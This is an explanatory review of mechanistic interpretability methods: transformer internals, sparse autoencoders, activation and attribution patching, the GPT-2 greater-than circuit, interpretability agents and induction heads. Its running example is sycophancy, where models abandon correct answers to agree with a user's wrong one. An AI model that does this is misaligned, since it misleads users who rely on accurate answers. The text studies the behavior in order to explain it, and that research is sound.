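# From Behavioral Quirks of Language Models to Testable Mechanistic Hypotheses

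## Behaviors, components and mechanistic hypotheses

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to act as assistants. Users keep finding odd behaviors in them, most of which were first found through black-box probing, which means studying a model only through its inputs and outputs. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for the causes of these behaviors in the numbers the network computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer.

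A language model may correctly answer C to a multiple-choice question but switch to B when the line "I think the answer is B" is added above it. This behavior, called sycophancy, is easy to reproduce. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured it in open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. After assistant training, these models switched to the user's wrong option on 12 to 52 percent of the exam questions they had answered correctly without the added line.

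Several explanations fit these outputs. Perhaps the model never learned the fact and was guessing. Perhaps it computes the right answer, but a later step overrides it in favor of the user's answer. The letter B may also become more likely just because it has recently appeared in the text. Or the model may treat any statement in its prompt as evidence, whoever makes it, and give this one too much weight.

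Further questioning can narrow down these explanations. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) tests for ignorance by asking the model, outside the conversation, to choose between a true and a false statement about the disputed fact. The two models in that study chose the true one more than 95 percent of the time, even for conversations in which they had given in on the first turn, so ignorance is a poor explanation there. Copying is harder to rule out. When Yao and colleagues replaced the opinion with a line that merely mentions the letter ("One of the listed options is B"), the models still moved toward B, by between a third and three quarters as much as when a user insists. The evidence account also has support. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that four frontier models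 follow a wrong claim far more often when it seems to come from a credible outside source than when it is the user's own belief.

Questioning the model cannot show whether the right answer was still present in the network when it produced B. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) mentions several studies in which the right answer was often still present in the intermediate layers, and *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tracks the preference for the correct option from layer to layer. Understanding such findings requires some knowledge of what a layer holds.

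### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Given the prompt *The nurse said that*, a transformer first splits the text into four tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers like because it is tiny by present standards, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of 12 layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position. This running vector is called the residual stream. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory because each layer adds to what earlier layers wrote without erasing it.

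Two kinds of component do the adding. One kind, the attention head, moves information between positions. The model has to predict the next word at *that*, so a head there compares the vector at *that* with the vectors at the earlier tokens. It turns these comparisons into attention weights that sum to one, then brings over a mix of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. If most of the weight falls on *nurse*, information about the nurse arrives at *that*. Separate sets of learned numbers determine the attention weights and the information the head moves, so a picture of the attention weights doesn't show what information was moved. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all.

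A multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately, without access to other tokens. It expands the position's vector into a larger set of numbers called neurons, sets the negative ones to roughly zero, and compresses the result back to the original size. It can add associations to the information already at that position, for instance that nurses work in hospitals.

Since the layers only ever add, the final vector at *that* is a plain sum:

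x = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

Here x₀ is the vector the model looked up at the start, and aₖ and mₖ are the contributions of the heads and the MLP in layer k. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) A last matrix turns x into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The sum lets a researcher work out how much each head or MLP added directly to the score of *she*. But a head in layer 4 can also affect that score indirectly, because it changes the input to every later layer, so the direct contributions alone do not explain the model.

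*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports probabilities of about 22.4 percent for *she* and 3.1 percent for *he* on this prompt. The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the logit for *he* is about 2.0 lower than the logit for *she*. When *man* replaces *nurse*, the probabilities become 2.4 percent for *she* and 31.5 percent for *he*, and the logit for *he* is about 2.6 higher. Most experiments in this field track a logit difference like this because it reduces a behavior to one number that can change by small or large amounts.

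### Features, directions and circuits

Heads, layers and neurons are the parts that engineers built into language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that these parts do not each have one function. Single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have looked for other units.

The simplest component is a direction, a fixed vector in the same space as the residual stream. To measure how far the residual stream vector at *nurse* points along this direction, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. If the result were high for *nurse*, *actress* and *queen* and low for *man* and *king*, we might suspect a gender direction.

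In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a structure in the space of activations (the numbers a network computes on a given input) whose strength predicts a concept and also affects the behavior that goes with it. Many known features are directions, but the definition also allows curved or multi-dimensional shapes. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the term inconsistently. Some use "feature" for the thing inside the model, others for the property of the text that it stands for, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. The internal sense is the one that matters for tracing a behavior.

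Superposition is one proposed explanation for why individual neurons respond to many different features. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network that can work despite a little interference between features could therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, and each neuron would then help represent many of them.

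A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to undo this mixing. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, it turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers a, rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list, and learns by minimizing

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term penalizes a bad reconstruction. The second penalizes the total size of the entries in a, which pushes most of them to zero. This describes x as a sum of a few features out of many thousands, each with its own direction. For *nurse*, one would hope to see an entry for medical occupations, perhaps one for femininity, and little else. The experimenter chooses λ and the number of entries in a, and both affect the outcome. With more entries, a feature that looked like a single unit may split into several finer ones.

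A circuit is a subset of the network's components or features, and the paths that carry information between them, that together produce some behavior. In an invented circuit for the nurse prompt, MLPs in the early layers might write a "female" feature into the vector at *nurse*. A head in a middle layer would then attend from *that* to *nurse* and copy the feature into the vector at *that*. The last matrix would convert the feature into a higher logit for *she*.

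### What makes a hypothesis mechanistic

That invented circuit has the form of a mechanistic hypothesis because it specifies parts, the order in which they act, and what passes between them. This matches the account of mechanism that Williams and colleagues take from the philosophy of science, in which entities and activities are organized to produce a phenomenon. The hypothesis also predicts what happens on prompts that weren't used to form it. The same head should carry gender in *The librarian said that* and matter much less in *The nurse opened the*, where the next word shouldn't be a pronoun.

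Most importantly, an intervention could refute the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, overwriting the early-layer vector at *nurse* with the one from the *man* prompt should make the lead of *she* collapse, and silencing the head instead should shrink it. If the lead survives both interventions, the hypothesis is doubtful, though silencing a head is the weaker test because later components sometimes make up for a missing one. Sharkey and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers break the network into parts, guess what the parts do and test the guess. If the test fails, they improve either the guess or the choice of parts.

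The behavioral regularity "models prefer *she* after professions that people associate with women" may be true, and it predicts outputs for untested professions, but networks with quite different internals could all fit it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) separates hypotheses that describe a pattern or forecast outcomes from causal hypotheses, which specify the effect of an intervention, and mechanistic hypotheses, which identify what produces that effect. The paper adds that a proposed mechanism should also identify the conditions under which the regularity fails. If two mechanisms fit all the observations, researchers have to design an intervention for which the two predict different results.

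Probes are a more likely source of confusion. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. If a probe can identify from the vector at *that* whether the sentence was about a nurse or a man, the information has reached that position, but the network may not use it. Vig and colleagues add that it is hard to separate what the network had learned from what the probe learned during its own training. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw a parallel with human vision, where scientists can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorize it. In the sycophancy case, a correct answer that a researcher can read from a middle layer is equally consistent with either a model that computes the correct answer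 and then overrides it or one whose later layers never use that answer.

An intervention goes further than a probe because it shows that the output depends on a component, but it does not show what the component does. Hu and colleagues use the example of zebra finches: briefly silencing one song region of the brain stops the singing immediately, but permanently damaging the same region disrupts it only temporarily. The brief silencing disrupted regions downstream, so its effect overstated what the silenced region contributed. They therefore treat a mechanism as the end of a sequence of separate findings: the information is present, later computation uses it, the component performs a particular operation on it, and the operations depend on one another in a particular way. Much published work establishes only the earlier findings, which is acceptable if it claims no more than those findings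 support.

### Behavioral testing and the search for circuits

Well before chatbots existed, researchers tested language models much as psychologists test people. They wrote sentence openings such as *The keys to the cabinet…* and checked whether the model preferred *are* to *is*, which requires it to track the subject past a distracting noun. Later test sets covered knowledge, reasoning, coding and safety. Williams and colleagues object to treating this work as a rival to studying a model's internals. Behavioral studies find the phenomena that need explaining, and carefully mapping where a model fails can provide evidence for one candidate algorithm over another.

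Barez and colleagues recount how research on model internals developed in parallel. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualized what the layers of an image classifier respond to. A year later, Karpathy and colleagues found neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks and brackets. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probing to build a large catalogue of what activations contain, though probing has the weakness already described.

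Vig and colleagues joined the two approaches in 2020 using mediation analysis, a technique from medical statistics. A drug may give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them may also affect the illness. Mediation analysis separates the effect that runs through the aspirin from the rest of the drug's effect. Here the treatment is changing *nurse* to *man* in the text, the outcome is the ratio of the probability of *he* to that of *she*, and the possible mediators are neurons and attention heads. The ratio rises from 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To get the indirect effect of one neuron, the researchers keep the text as *nurse* and set only that neuron to the value it takes for *man*. To get the direct effect, they change the text to *man* and hold the neuron at its value for *nurse*. Unlike a doctor, who can never observe the same patient both with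 and without the drug, a researcher can run the same sentence through a network under as many conditions as they like.

On 2,873 sentences built from 17 templates and 169 professions, the average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in an untrained copy, so the bias came from training. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were mostly in the embedding layer, which holds the vector looked up for each token, and in the first layer after it. The analysis of attention heads used longer sentences, such as *The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she…*, where the model has to work out whom the pronoun refers to. Changing 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

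This concentration is striking, but ten heads can match the net effect even when the others are active, because many of the others pushed the opposite way. The neuron and head results also come from different sentences and do not trace a single path from word to pronoun. The study established where the effect is located and gave some hints about the components' roles. Of the three strongest heads, one attended to the stereotypical candidate, one to the words just after it, and one to the other candidate.

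The circuits program aimed to identify the roles of components directly. Olah and colleagues set it out in 2020 for image models, proposing that networks consist of meaningful features joined by algorithms people can understand. Later work on language models identified attention heads that continue repeated patterns (2022) and a circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence (2023). By 2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

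### What recent surveys regard as settled

Nobody disputes the arithmetic of the transformer, since people designed it. Barez and colleagues also count as real achievements the extraction of interpretable features, the discovery of circuits for particular tasks, and interventions that change behavior in a targeted way. They are more cautious about the general theory. There is good evidence that some concepts correspond to directions, since simple probes work on many of them and adding a single direction to the activations can shift behavior as intended. But there are clear counterexamples to the claim that all concepts do. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because a neuron can respond to several features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

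Mechanistic explanations also tend to be incomplete. An experiment can confirm that one pathway matters without showing how many others do the same thing. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, but many behaviors extend over a whole reply.

The surveys also disagree about whether there is one correct way to divide up a network. Sharkey and colleagues write of dividing it at its natural boundaries. Williams and colleagues doubt that a unique set of such boundaries exists, and would judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. The evidence that Hu and colleagues collect tends to support the second view, at least for small units. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same kind of data can learn different individual features that occupy the same larger subspaces. Some circuits keep the same overall algorithm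 as a model trains or grows, but the heads that carry it out change.

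## How a behavior is turned into a testable hypothesis

A strange answer in one conversation may be an accident of wording or random sampling, so researchers first check that they can produce the behavior on demand. They write many prompts of the same form and measure how often the behavior appears. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) does this for a small piece of arithmetic. Given *The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17*, GPT-2 small usually continues with two digits above 32. The researchers generated 10,000 such sentences with different nouns and start years. They left out years such as 1700, which GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as a single token. The token *17* is therefore never followed by *00* in ordinary text, so a low score for *00* would have reflected tokenization rather than arithmetic.

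To score the model, they added up the probabilities of all endings above the start year and subtracted the probabilities of the rest. GPT-2 averaged 81.7 percent, on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that always answered 99 would score well too, so they also measured the jump in probability from the year just before the start year to the year just after it. This jump averaged 6 percentage points, so the output does depend on the start year.

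### Minimal pairs

The next step is to write a second prompt that differs from the first only in what triggers the behavior. Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. Almost any ending is valid after *The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17*, so whatever rules out endings below 32 in the first prompt should now behave differently.

In activation patching, the choice of second prompt determines which parts of the model an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example *The Colosseum is in*. Comparing it with *The Louvre is in* reveals the parts that process the landmark, while comparing it with the same sentence in Italian reveals the parts that respond to the language. Each comparison misses parts that respond equally to both of its prompts. For multiple-choice questions, *When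 Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two sets of pairs, one that changes the letter of the correct option and one that changes its content.

Some earlier work added random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping in a similar word. When they looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping did. They suspect that noise breaks the mechanism being studied. On sentences such as *When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to*, certain heads normally put an average attention weight of 0.58 on *Mary*. Swapping the names left this pattern intact, with the roles exchanged, but noise split the attention almost evenly between the two names. They recommend swapping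 wherever a suitable word exists.

### Choosing a number

For the sycophancy example, a natural measure is the logit difference between the correct option C and the user's option B. Suppose it is +4 on the plain question and −2 once the user says "I think the answer is B". A researcher copies one internal vector from the plain run into the run with the opinion (the target run), and the difference there becomes +2.5. To compare results across prompts, researchers normalize it:

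(patched − target) / (plain − target) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

The copied vector undid three quarters of the opinion's effect. A value of 0 would mean the copy changed nothing, 1 would mean it fully restored the original preference, and a negative value would mean it pushed the model further toward B. If the opinion hardly changes the model's preference, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless.

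Probabilities are a less reliable guide than the logit difference. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer, as two heads do in the John and Mary task. After the swap, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two heads when they used probability, but found both with the logit difference. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of a component that raises both candidate answers' logits equally, which is the reason *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives for preferring it.

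The logit difference can still be misleading, because a patch that only damages the network tends to bring the logits of all answers closer together. In the invented example, this could move the difference from −2 to 0 and give a score of 0.33 without restoring anything. Checking the logits of B and C separately helps detect this.

Many behaviors extend over a whole reply, so they have no pair of competing tokens. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) instead traces what contributes to an activation direction that represents the behavior.

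### Reading the intermediate layers

The logit lens is a first check that takes little compute. It applies the network's last matrix to the residual stream after a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to rank the possible next tokens at that depth. In the sycophancy example, C might rank above B through layer 18 and below it from layer 19 on, which would suggest looking for the cause near those layers. The same calculation on a single head's output shows which tokens that head directly promotes.

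However, training fitted the last matrix to final-layer vectors, and earlier layers may represent the same information differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens instead learns a separate translation for each layer. Like a probe, either lens shows only that the information is present in a layer.

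### Patching, from coarse to fine

Activation patching tests whether the output depends on that information. The researcher runs the plain prompt and saves its activations, then runs the target prompt twice, first unchanged and then with one saved activation replacing the corresponding one. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one position after one layer, then moving to single heads, MLPs or neurons where the effect appears.

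*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies the first stage to the familiar quirk that telling a model not to use a word can backfire. On 250 prompts, the experimenters copied activations from a run without the instruction into the run with it, one layer at a time. They patched the residual stream in one experiment and only the attention output in another. As a check for programming mistakes, they confirmed that patching nothing reproduced the original probability exactly.

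Patching the residual stream at the last position always works in late layers, because the copied vector already contains the answer. The informative result is the layer at which patching begins to work. Zhang and Nanda found that patching a window of neighboring MLPs together typically gave a peak effect at least 20 percent higher than the sum of the single-layer effects, so such an effect should be attributed to the whole window rather than to its middle layer.

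An ordinary patch also changes everything computed afterwards. Path patching restricts the change to one route, such as from one attention head to a specific later MLP, so it can show which components feed into which others.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behavior if removing its contribution stops the behavior, and sufficient if adding that contribution produces it. Patching can test both. If copying from the plain run into the opinion run brings back C, whatever the opinion changed at that spot was necessary for the switch to B. If copying in the other direction makes the model answer B to the plain question, the same change is sufficient. (Heimersheim and Nanda treat the correct answer as the behavior to explain, so they attach the two words to the opposite directions.)

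The two tests can give different results. Suppose two heads each carry the user's opinion to the last token, and either one is enough to cause the switch. Removing one changes nothing because the other still causes the switch, so a removal test misses both heads, while an addition test finds both. If the model switches only when both heads carry the opinion, removing either one prevents the switch, and adding one alone does nothing. Removal tests also understate a component's importance when later components compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which compensation made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution, so the original component looked less than a third as important as it was.

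Ablation tests a component by removing its contribution, and it needs no second prompt. The researcher sets the component's output to zero or, better, to its average over many prompts, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. Ablation is less selective than patching because it removes everything the component contributes, including information unrelated to the user's opinion. It can also give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

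In steering, the researcher adds a direction, multiplied by some strength, to the residual stream while the model writes. If this makes the model agree with mistaken users, the direction is sufficient to produce agreement at that strength. The model may still use a different mechanism when it agrees without steering, because a strong enough intervention can produce the same output in another way. To test whether the direction is necessary, the researcher subtracts it when the model would ordinarily give a sycophantic answer and checks whether the model still agrees.

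A probe shows that information is present in the model's activations. Patching activations between two prompts shows that the output depends on something that differs between them. Steering shows that the model responds to a direction, though it may not normally use that direction.

### Controls and new prompts

Patching any twenty heads may change an answer, so the experiment needs controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two. In one, the experimenters patch the same heads with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens. In the other, they patch the same number of randomly chosen heads outside the proposed circuit. They attribute the effect to the circuit only if the real patch does better than both controls.

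A search over hundreds of components will also find some that matter only for the prompts used in the search, so researchers hold out other prompts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* divides 69 prompts into 50 for finding the heads, 10 for validation and 9 for the final test. This is the right design, but with only nine test prompts, a single prompt changes the success rate by 11 percentage points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence as a combination of results: patching restores the behavior, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

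### Faster estimates

GPT-2 small has almost 37,000 MLP neurons, and exact patching needs a separate run for each one on every prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference changes as each activation changes slightly:

estimated effect = gradient × (plain activation − target activation)

If a neuron has the value 1 in the target run and 4 in the plain run, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5. This assumes the effect keeps growing at the same rate. If it levels off once the neuron reaches 2, the true effect is 0.5.

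Such errors can be large. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured them on the five most important components in each task, as a share of the full range of true effects. On the greater-than task, the average error was 44 percent in GPT-2 and 7 percent in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model. On factual recall in Pythia-410M, it was 69 percent. In the John and Mary task, exact patching ranked one GPT-2 head 7th, but the estimate ranked it 27th, low enough for a search to drop it. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change. They compute how strongly the effect curves and correct the estimate only for components where this curvature is large by comparison. In one test on GPT-2, this gave 97 percent of the benefit of correcting every component with 28 percent of the computation.

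In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use the fact that many of attribution patching's errors on a prompt have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly and shift the other estimates by the sample's median error. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, this reduced the error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. Errors remain, so there is still reason to confirm any shortlist with exact patches.

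Other tools, such as ACDC, automate the search for connections. ACDC repeatedly deletes the connection whose removal affects the output least until a small circuit remains (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026).

### Heads, neurons, features or directions

Heads are few and show where information comes from. Neurons are much finer, but many researchers had assumed that they were too mixed to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated them on 40 others. Their score for a circuit has the same form as the normalized logit difference:

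faithfulness = (circuit only − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Faithfulness was close to 1 with about 200 MLP neurons left active and the others set to their averages. Ablating those 200 instead brought the same ratio close to 0. With a good attribution method, circuits built from neurons were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

Features are often easier to name than neurons, but the part of the activations that the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays unexplained. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is software that links features into attribution graphs and lets the user set a feature to a new value to check its supposed role. A direction is the most convenient unit for steering because one vector can capture the combined effect of many heads and neurons. For the same reason, finding a direction does not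 show which components wrote it or which ones read it.

### The greater-than circuit

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find out how GPT-2 completes the sentence about the war. They replaced the activations along one path at a time with those from the 01 sentence and measured how much the score fell. The strongest direct influences on the output were the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 (the last four, counting from 0) and one attention head in layer 9. MLPs have no direct access to earlier tokens, so other components had to bring the start year to the last position. They then patched the paths into these MLPs and found a handful of attention heads in layers 5 to 9.

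The heads attend from the last token to the start year, and the logit lens shows that they most strongly promote the start year itself, here *32*. MLPs 9 and 10 promote the years above it. MLP 11 mainly promotes the first fifty or so of those years, which may limit the length of the war. MLP 8 shows no such pattern. Patching its direct path to the output lowered performance by 14 percent, while patching its paths through the later MLPs lowered it by 39 percent, so it contributes mostly by changing their input.

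This led to the hypothesis that the heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence and the MLPs raise the scores of later years. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, the team fed the real sentence through the circuit's paths and the 01 sentence through everything else. The score was 72.7 percent, compared with 81.7 percent for the intact model. When they swapped the two sentences, the score fell to −36.6 percent, which means GPT-2 favored impossible endings. Other circuits of similar size and location did very badly if they broke the route from the start year through the heads to the MLPs.

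Most of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 could be patched with almost no effect. Each neuron can only strengthen or weaken a fixed pattern of output years, so no single neuron computes greater-than, but the ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of it.

An intervention can show that a model makes little use of a pattern that seems to explain its behavior. When the researchers plotted the activations that enter the MLPs, the start years lay in order along a curve, which suggested that the model used this ordering to compare years. But removing the plotted dimensions changed little, and erasing all the year information that a linear probe could read from the heads' output lowered the score only to 64.7 percent.

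The team then tried new prompts. The circuit alone recovered 98.8 percent of performance on sentences of the form *started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17*, and 88.9 percent on price ranges. On a bare list of rising years it recovered 67.8 percent, and adding one MLP and two heads raised this to 90.3 percent. The circuit also explains why GPT-2 gets *The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17* wrong. GPT-2 uses the same components and still predicts a number above 32, even though the war could not have started after it ended. On *1732 is smaller than 17*, where the circuit would have helped, GPT-2 relies on other components and repeats 32. GPT-2 therefore does not have a general ability to compare numbers. The team could not determine whether the MLPs compute the comparison or look up memorized lists of later years.

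### Agents that explain circuits

Software can now do much of the search for components, but working out what each one does still takes a researcher a lot of time. Several groups have given this job to AI agents, language models that choose experiments and run them. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six published circuits, including the greater-than circuit, along with example prompts and tools for the logit lens, patching and attention patterns. In each round, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses about a component and chose the next experiments. GPT-5 then judged which published descriptions the agent's explanations matched.

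The agent did fairly well, but so did a version that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments. An agent can evidently match the published account without much investigation. When asked directly, Claude could list the heads of the John and Mary circuit and their roles from memory. It could also guess a plausible mechanism for a task whose paper it did not appear to recall. The greater-than circuit must be particularly easy to guess, since the published account has only two groups of components. Anyone who knows that heads move information and MLPs transform it could get both roughly right.

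The agent relied on the experimental results as well as on memory. When Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled data into the results for the John and Mary task, its accuracy held up at first but fell sharply once more than 70 percent of the mixture was shuffled. The published answers can also be wrong, in which case an agent would lose points for a correct description. One paper had labeled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 new texts the previous token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time.

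Circuits whose roles are known by construction avoid some of these problems. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, such as computing the fraction of tokens so far that are *x*. Its agent, HyVE, observes a component, states a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. Using models from early 2026, HyVE assigned up to 79 percent of components to the right category and identified up to 83 percent of the tasks. Most failures came at the testing stage. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52 percent of its code runs finished without an error.

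Checking an agent's answer against a reliable answer key reveals little about how the agent reached it. On 31 of these circuits, the general coding agent Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did, but it ran a causal test on only 15. It relied on observation alone for 12 and inferred the task from the examples for the other 4, without loading the model. Skipping causal tests is risky in larger networks. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, HyVE described 8 of 10 components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often treated suggestive logit-lens readings as causal evidence.

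Haklay and colleagues propose a way to check how an agent groups attention heads without knowing the correct grouping. If two heads belong in the same group, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. On the five circuits they tested, the published groupings scored well above random ones, and the agent's groupings usually fell in between. The check can show that two heads are interchangeable, but it doesn't test the agent's description of what they do, which could still be wrong.

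## In-context learning: induction heads and function vectors

The greater-than circuit explains how one small model finishes one kind of sentence, but in-context learning is a much broader behavior. Given *France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:*, a language model will usually continue with *Cairo*, even though the prompt never mentions capitals and the model's weights stay fixed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, drew wide attention to this behavior. Its prompts gave several solved examples of a task, such as sums or English-to-French translations, followed by a new case. The obvious measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of new cases the model gets right.

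Another measure needs no tasks at all. Models predict the later tokens of a text better than the earlier ones, since they have more context to draw on. The loss at a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared the average loss at two positions:

token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

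(They subtracted in the opposite order. With the order used here, a larger difference means more learning from context.) If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.10 at the 50th position and 0.15 at the 500th, the losses are 2.30 and 1.90, a difference of 0.40.

Researchers used "in-context learning" to mean both few-shot performance and the difference in loss between early and late tokens in a context. Olsson and colleagues preferred the loss difference because it does not depend on which tasks a researcher picks. They acknowledged that it cannot isolate any particular behavior, but expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average.

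### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If A was followed by B earlier and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely: [A][B]…[A] → [B]. For example, suppose a story has mentioned *The Dursleys*, which the tokenizer splits into *The*, *D*, *urs* and *leys*. When *urs* appears for the second time, the head makes *leys* more likely.

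The mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at the first *leys* therefore also records that *urs* came before it. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, *urs*, with the predecessor recorded at each earlier position. The best match is at the first *leys*, so the head attends mostly to that position. It then copies *leys* to the current position, which raises the logit for *leys* as the next token.

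A model with only one layer cannot do this, because the induction head depends on what the previous-token head has already written. The rule also works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raise that token's logit.

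### The evidence for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They studied 34 models throughout training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed nearly constant. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed no such jump and did not form induction heads.

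Most of the predictions that changed during the jump involved repeated text. On the opening of a *Harry Potter* book, the models got better at predicting the end of *The Dursleys* and worse at predicting *Potter* in the first appearance of *Mrs Potter*. They got worse at the second because *Dursley* had followed both earlier cases of *Mrs*, and an induction head should predict *Dursley* again.

Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so the team also intervened. They changed the architecture so that a head could compare the current token with a blend of each earlier token and its predecessor, which gives one head the information it would otherwise need from a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the token-loss difference.

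The evidence was much weaker for large models. The team had no ablations for them and only about 15 snapshots of each one's training, so the two changes could coincide without being closely linked. They noted that the jump might occur when a model learns the general ability to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but as medium and correlational for large ones.

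"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model do more than literal copying. One attended from a word in a sentence to the matching part of its translation. Another handled lines such as *June grape: 1* and *blue pear: 3*, where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines with the right combination, although the words were often different. This suggests a looser rule, in which the head matches similar items rather than identical ones. A few examples cannot show how much of in-context learning works this way.

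### Function vectors

Literal copying cannot produce *Cairo* from a prompt that doesn't contain it. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that carry information about the task itself. They did much of the work on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads.

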